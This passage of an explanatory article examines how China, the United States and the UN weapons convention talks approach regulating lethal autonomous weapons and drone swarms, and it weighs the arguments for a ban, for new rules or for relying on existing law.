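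China's version is so narrow because it covers only weapons with all of the listed traits. A ban on weapons with any one of them would be too broad, since an ordinary artillery shell is lethal and nobody can recall it. But the list includes the words "not limited to", and China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so its negotiators left themselves room to accept something broader.

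According to the same paper, acceptable weapons are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. A swarm that keeps attacking while jammed would not qualify as acceptable, but it would not be unacceptable either, because it has a stop command that would work if the link were working. The most plausible kind of swarm therefore falls between the two categories. China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so the PLA would judge its own swarms.

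China has also called for restraint. According to the South China Morning Post, its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented an earlier position paper in December 2021 and said that great powers in particular should hold back in developing AI weapons. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that such weapon systems "should remain under human control". A year later, the ministry supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", without saying what the conditions were. China's *Working paper* (2025), from that November, asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, and for decisions by consensus.

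China could hold these positions because it wants to support a treaty without having one soon, or because it sincerely thinks the technology is too immature to define. The documents don't show which.

### The American directive

The United States has a public rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The law paper *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and under the directive, what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

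The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. If a weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. If an uncrewed system that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous loses communications, it may not select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

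An American version of Beihang's hawk-modelled drones would probably not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and similar equipment. A swarm that searched for launchers on its own would need the review, but could pass it.

The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other country. Its advantage over the Chinese position is that outsiders can read it, ask whether a particular weapon went through the review, and notice if the text changes. But outsiders can't see how strictly officials apply it or how often they waive it.

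### Thirteen years in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Diplomats first met on the subject in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's decisions require consensus, so any one government can block them.

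The group met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 to work on a common text. On the last day, 4 September 2026, the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock" and come back later to finish. They adopted the report that night. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, called it a first step towards talks on a treaty.

The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair interpreted "specific group of targets" to include a particular formation that people have picked out, but not a class of targets within which the system itself decides what to attack. A weapon used in the latter way therefore still counts as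 a lethal autonomous weapon.

This covers many more systems than China's five traits do. If an officer orders the hawks to destroy any attack drone that enters a zone, the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon, provided it can kill. If the officer selects five approaching drones and orders an immediate attack on them, it may not be, even though the software still decides which hawk attacks which drone. The chair added that the test is what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose, so a swarm that could choose its own targets might count even when a person chooses them.

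Under the report, states that use such weapons should keep them under a responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and make it possible to stop them where feasible. Delegates interpreted even this modest text differently. Turkey stated for the record that the text did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complains that a few delegations forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. China briefly welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step.

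In October the question went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, and in 2024 it passed that year's resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. These resolutions show where most governments stand but are not binding.

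The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Members never adopted an agenda and spent the week in informal talks. A Japanese news article based on the conference documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), covers the main proposals on autonomous weapons and the decision that emerged overnight on 20–21 November.

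| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Decision | A document whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts' new mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, an advance on their previous mandate, which was only to collect elements for one. But Rauf points out that the decision avoids the word "negotiate", and that Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". The group's 2028 report is supposed to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

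China was not publicly among the main opponents of negotiations. Lex International, a Geneva group quoted in the AFP story, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the key ones. With the United States and Russia blocking a binding text, China has had little need to reveal what it would accept.

### A ban, new rules or existing law

Campaigners for a ban argue that machines should never make some decisions. Human Rights Watch adds that developers' biases can end up in a weapon, and that an operator who does not understand why a system targeted someone cannot correct it in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, with limits on the rest. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers set a precedent by banning the weapon before any army had used it. China cited that protocol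 in its 2022 paper.

However, a laser designed to blind is a distinct object with little other use, while an autonomous swarm may differ from a supervised one only in a line of software, which an army can change the night before an attack and no inspector would find. A total ban would also take away the defence that looks most promising against large numbers of cheap drones. The ICRC's version largely avoids that problem because it would allow hawks that attack only drones, but inspectors would still be unable to detect the change in software.

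The case for regulation is that the risk depends heavily on how a swarm is used. In the truck example, reducing the area cut the false matches from 258 to 0.3 with the same software. A rule limiting area, time and targets would let a navy defend its ships but forbid a swarm from roaming over a city. Austria also wants common rules to prevent a "myriad of national approaches" to the same law.

Commanders set these limits, and in a hard war they will want to widen them. Outsiders cannot check what area a swarm was given. Terms such as "context-appropriate human judgement", which the December draft used throughout, would allow almost any practice that an army was willing to defend. The rules would work best where armies already had a reason to follow them, such as to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. Written limits would at least give investigators something to compare with a drone's records,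 if they could obtain those records.

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever the weapon. The US paper for the conference argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that governments can revise a non-binding document quickly as technology changes. The argument about civilians has some merit, because a drone that aborts when a radar switches off, or waits until a bus has passed, could do less harm than a frightened gunner or an artillery barrage.

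The rules were written for people who look at a target and judge it. They require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. If an officer approves "missile launchers" as a class of target and the drone picks the vehicle 40 minutes later, it is disputed whether the officer has verified anything. Governments can disagree on this even when they agree on the law, and not all of them have joined the same treaties. Turkey said in September that it had not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these duties, and that it did not accept that all of them bind it as customary law. China has joined the treaty, but the United States has not.

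The December draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to the ICRC, a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Under such a rule, an officer would have to be able to estimate before launch how many vehicles a swarm would wrongly attack. A competent test programme could produce that estimate for five hawk-modelled drones guarding a base, but it is doubtful that anybody could produce one for 96 drones over Taiwan with their radios jammed.
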